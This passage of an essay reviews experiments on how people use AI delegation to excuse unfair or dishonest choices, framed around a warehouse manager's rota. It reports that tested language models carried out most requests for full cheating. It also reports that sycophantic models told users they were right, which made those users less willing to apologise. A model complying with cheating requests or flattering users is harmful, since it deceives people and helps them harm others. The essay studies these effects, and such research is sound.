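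They had no evidence for this, because the researchers told them nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. The researchers had in fact trained it on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the kind of people who could have served as the human delegate.

The second experiment suggests that convenience led some of these participants to believe that computers are good at comparing charities, though the belief may have been sincere. In that experiment, the decision was only hypothetical for some participants, and afterwards everyone rated how well an AI can make such decisions.

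| Delegate on offer | Delegated, hypothetical decision | Delegated, real decision | Rating of AI's ability, hypothetical (1 to 5) | Rating of AI's ability, real (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.92% | 29.74% | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Another participant | 20.67% | 15.93% | 2.47 | 2.47 |

People thought better of the AI when the decision was real and they could delegate it to the AI. Among people who could delegate only to a human, ratings did not differ when the decision was real. Hüholt and Szech see this as a kind of moral wiggle room, since nobody knows quite how good an AI's moral judgement is and people can believe whatever suits them.

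These participants also rated the AI as more capable of feelings such as compassion and guilt, though not of planning or foresight. People who want to hand a moral decision to a machine might find that belief comforting. A more innocent explanation is that people with a real decision to make and an AI on offer have good reason to think about what an AI can do, and might honestly come to think more of it. But it's hard to see why careful thought about a choice of charity would lead anyone to credit an AI with more capacity for compassion or guilt.

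The change in belief was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If we randomly picked one person who faced a real decision and one who faced a hypothetical one, the first would have the higher opinion of the AI about 55% of the time. Even the highest average rating, 2.81, was below the middle of the scale, so most people were not persuading themselves that the AI was wise.

A more serious limitation is that participants had no money of their own at stake. The whole donation went to charity whatever they chose, so they could avoid only the discomfort of choosing. The experiment shows that people may adjust their beliefs to justify handing over a decision, but not that they do so to cheat someone.

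Two earlier experiments that Hüholt and Szech describe come closer to the manager's situation. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) found that sharing a decision with a computer made people more selfish, about as much as sharing it with another person did. Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that people leave a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefits them. A manager who lets a mistake in the rota stand when it favours him would be doing the same thing.

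### Explicit rules and vague goals

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how the way people instruct a machine affects their honesty. They randomly assigned 597 people to report ten private die rolls themselves or have a machine report them, with higher numbers paying more. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among people who had to specify what the machine should report for each possible roll, to about 50% among those who trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples, and to between 12% and 16% among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results. This supports the prediction that a precise rule takes away some excuses, because people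 asked for much less cheating when they had to spell it out. The dial may exaggerate the difference, because if only one of its seven settings counted as honest, people who set it at random would look honest only 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported. They also gave people's written instructions to four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). The models carried out about 95% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls and 60% in a tax game, compared with 25% to 40% for human agents. Newer models have since replaced these four, so the figures don't show how a current system would respond.

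People can also influence an AI without instructing it, because many systems learn from the choices of large numbers of people. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much a participant's choices affected the training of an algorithm. When responsibility was more widely shared, participants chose more selfishly and the resulting algorithm favoured selfish decisions, although nobody's financial incentives had changed. A scheduling system that learned from thousands of managers could likewise learn to favour selfish decisions, because each manager could tell himself that his own choices hardly counted.

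### Does the AI take the blame?

Delegating to an AI helps people escape blame only if others accept the excuse, and the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes an experiment in which people could hand a logic task to another participant or to an algorithm programmed to perform exactly as well. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, people who delegated a task that turned out badly were punished less if they had given it to the algorithm.

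Working with an AI may not shield people from blame. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants judged a team that had caused a morally bad outcome. They held a human member more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. The proposed explanation is that the human seems to have acted more autonomously.

Whether advice comes from an AI or a human seems to make little difference to punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could spend points worth real money to punish someone who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice from an AI or a human. They punished about equally in both cases, even though they held human advisers more responsible than AI ones.

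These results may be consistent, because a person who hands over a whole task has less to do than one who works beside a machine or takes its advice. If that explains the differences, a system that produced the rota without the manager's help would protect him most, and one that only suggested it would protect him least.

Dong and Bocian (2024), whose work Hüholt and Szech also describe, found that people attribute more responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions than for other people's. This is the same double standard, except that people now use the AI to excuse themselves. It suggests that a manager who delegates a decision to an AI may find the excuse more convincing than his staff do, and that delegating could protect his opinion of himself even if it did little for his reputation.

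### When people choose the rule in advance

Some experiments have found that people act more fairly when they act through a machine. Celso de Melo and colleagues reported in 2018 that people made fairer offers in bargaining games when they programmed an agent to play for them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on how AI affects cooperation, cites such work as evidence that delegation can be beneficial.

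In one of de Melo's games, recipients could turn down their own share but couldn't reduce what the other player kept, so fear of rejection doesn't explain the fairer offers. The researchers also found that people were fairer when they decided in advance without an agent. Programming a machine may therefore make people fairer because it makes them think about a range of situations before they are in one.

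If so, when people decide could matter as much as whether they use a machine. A participant who has just lost a coin flip knows what she will lose by being honest, whereas someone writing a program has to decide what to do before she knows whether she'll need an excuse. But the people who gave explicit rules for reporting die rolls also decided in advance, and they were less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves. Perhaps people who program an agent to bargain think about the other party, while overstating a die roll harms nobody in particular.

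Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) kept some people from knowing which choice would benefit them. Their five studies, with 2,508 participants in total, drew on the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, the idea that people should choose the principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. Participants belonged to a group in which some members were better placed than others to earn rewards. They chose whether the group's AI assistant would follow a principle of helping the worst-off members or one of increasing the group's total.

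People who didn't know their own position were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off, and more often explained their choice in terms of fairness. They were also more likely to stand by that choice once they knew their position and had a selfish reason to change it, and in this respect they behaved better than Batson's coin flippers.

However, standing by a principle one has already explained differs from accepting a bad result in private. Weidinger's participants couldn't secretly use one principle while pretending that the assistant had followed another. The studies give good reason to have people choose the rule before they know their own position, but they don't show that people would stick to the rule if they could quietly override the AI.

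In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed people about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Most approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers.

The surveys show a conflict between principle and self-interest, with little sign of pretence. The answers seem hypocritical, and they fit the suspicion that people want machines to hold others to rules they wouldn't accept for themselves, but the respondents admitted to both preferences, so they weren't trying to look more self-sacrificing than they were. A person can also think it admirable to die for ten strangers without thinking that anyone has a duty to buy a car that will make him do it. Sie made a similar point about the coin toss.

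### Assistants that tell users they were right

An AI system that respects its user's wishes might let him avoid comparing his conduct with his standards. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter and agree with their users, shows what could happen then. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 stories from an online forum where members had judged that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

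In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that the researchers had modified either to endorse what people had done or not to. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, the researchers report similar effects in three experiments with 2,405 participants.

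The flattering AI was also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Imagining the other person's feelings made Batson's participants more generous, so this omission could be part of how flattery does harm. But the models differed in several ways, so the analysis can't show which difference changed people's minds.

The comparison also doesn't show that flattery makes people worse than they would be without any AI. The other group talked to a model that didn't endorse their behaviour, and some of the difference may come from people in that group becoming more apologetic. In addition, the experiments measured what people said they would do, and people may not make the apologies they promise.

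Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who made their decisions without a chatbot. Each of their 1,500 participants worked through ten of 30 tasks, which included dividing money in a dictator game. They said which way they were leaning, in some cases talked to an AI, and then decided. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% expected this to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

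Instead, the conversations brought people's choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks. Even when the researchers told the AI to be more flattering, it didn't push people's choices further apart than having no conversation did. The researchers suggest that an agreeable assistant can still mention things people hadn't thought of, and that this information outweighs the flattery.

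That is reassuring, but it doesn't mean that the AI made people fairer. Suppose half of people lean towards selfishness and would give $1 out of $10, while the other half lean towards generosity and would give $5. If a conversation moves them to $1.50 and $4.50, their choices are closer together, but recipients still get $3 on average.

The two sets of experiments also differ in timing. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for advice before they decided, while Cheng's discussed something they had already done. Someone who hasn't yet decided may welcome a good argument against her first idea, but once she has acted, she has something to defend. A manager might therefore get useful advice by asking an assistant how to draw up a fair rota, but a comforting excuse by asking it whether last week's rota was fair.

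### How the predictions stand

Apparently nobody has run Batson's coin procedure with an AI in place of the coin. The rigged computer draw in the third study of *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* resembles that setup in some ways, but the students couldn't tell the computer what they meant by fairness, ask it to try again, or blame it for how it interpreted their request.

The predictions about the warehouse manager therefore have to rely on experiments that tested something else.

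| Prediction | Verdict | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most managers will ask the AI for fairness | Untested | No experiment here let people choose between asking an AI for a fair division and openly taking the better share |
| Asking will raise their opinion of themselves, even if they ignore the result | Untested | People feel less responsible after delegating, which is a different effect |
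| The results will still favour them | Supported for delegation in general, untested after a request for fairness | Principals kept more through human agents, and people asked for more cheating through vague interfaces, but people who programmed a bargaining agent were fairer |
| Managers who most want to seem moral will ask most often, without being much fairer afterwards | Weakly supported | Prosocial people involved ChatGPT more often, and people who involved it gave less |
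| A precise rule will remove some excuses but won't be enough | First part supported, second untested | Far more people were honest when they had to write explicit rules, but they had no losing result to rerun or edit |
| A report that only the manager sees will have little effect | Untested | None of these experiments showed people a private record of their own unfairness |
| Taking a worse-off colleague's position will help more than another line about fairness | Partly supported | People who didn't know their own position more often told an AI to help the worst-off, but nobody compared this with a reminder about fairness |

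None of the predictions has clearly failed, but experiments have barely tested them. The biggest gap in the evidence is that almost no participants had claimed to want fairness. Someone who turns a dial towards profit is openly asking for profit, even if she would rather not know how the machine will get it.

The fairer offers that people made through bargaining agents come closest to contradicting the prediction. If managers behaved the same way, a rota would be fairer when they wrote its rules than when they assigned the shifts by hand. But managers can edit a rota before anyone else sees it, whereas de Melo's participants couldn't secretly change an offer after the agent had made it.

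We also don't know whether he would agree to a system that posted the first draw automatically. Hüholt and Szech's participants gave up control of a decision quite readily, but they had nothing to lose by doing so. We would learn most from the reluctance of people who might have to work the night shift.
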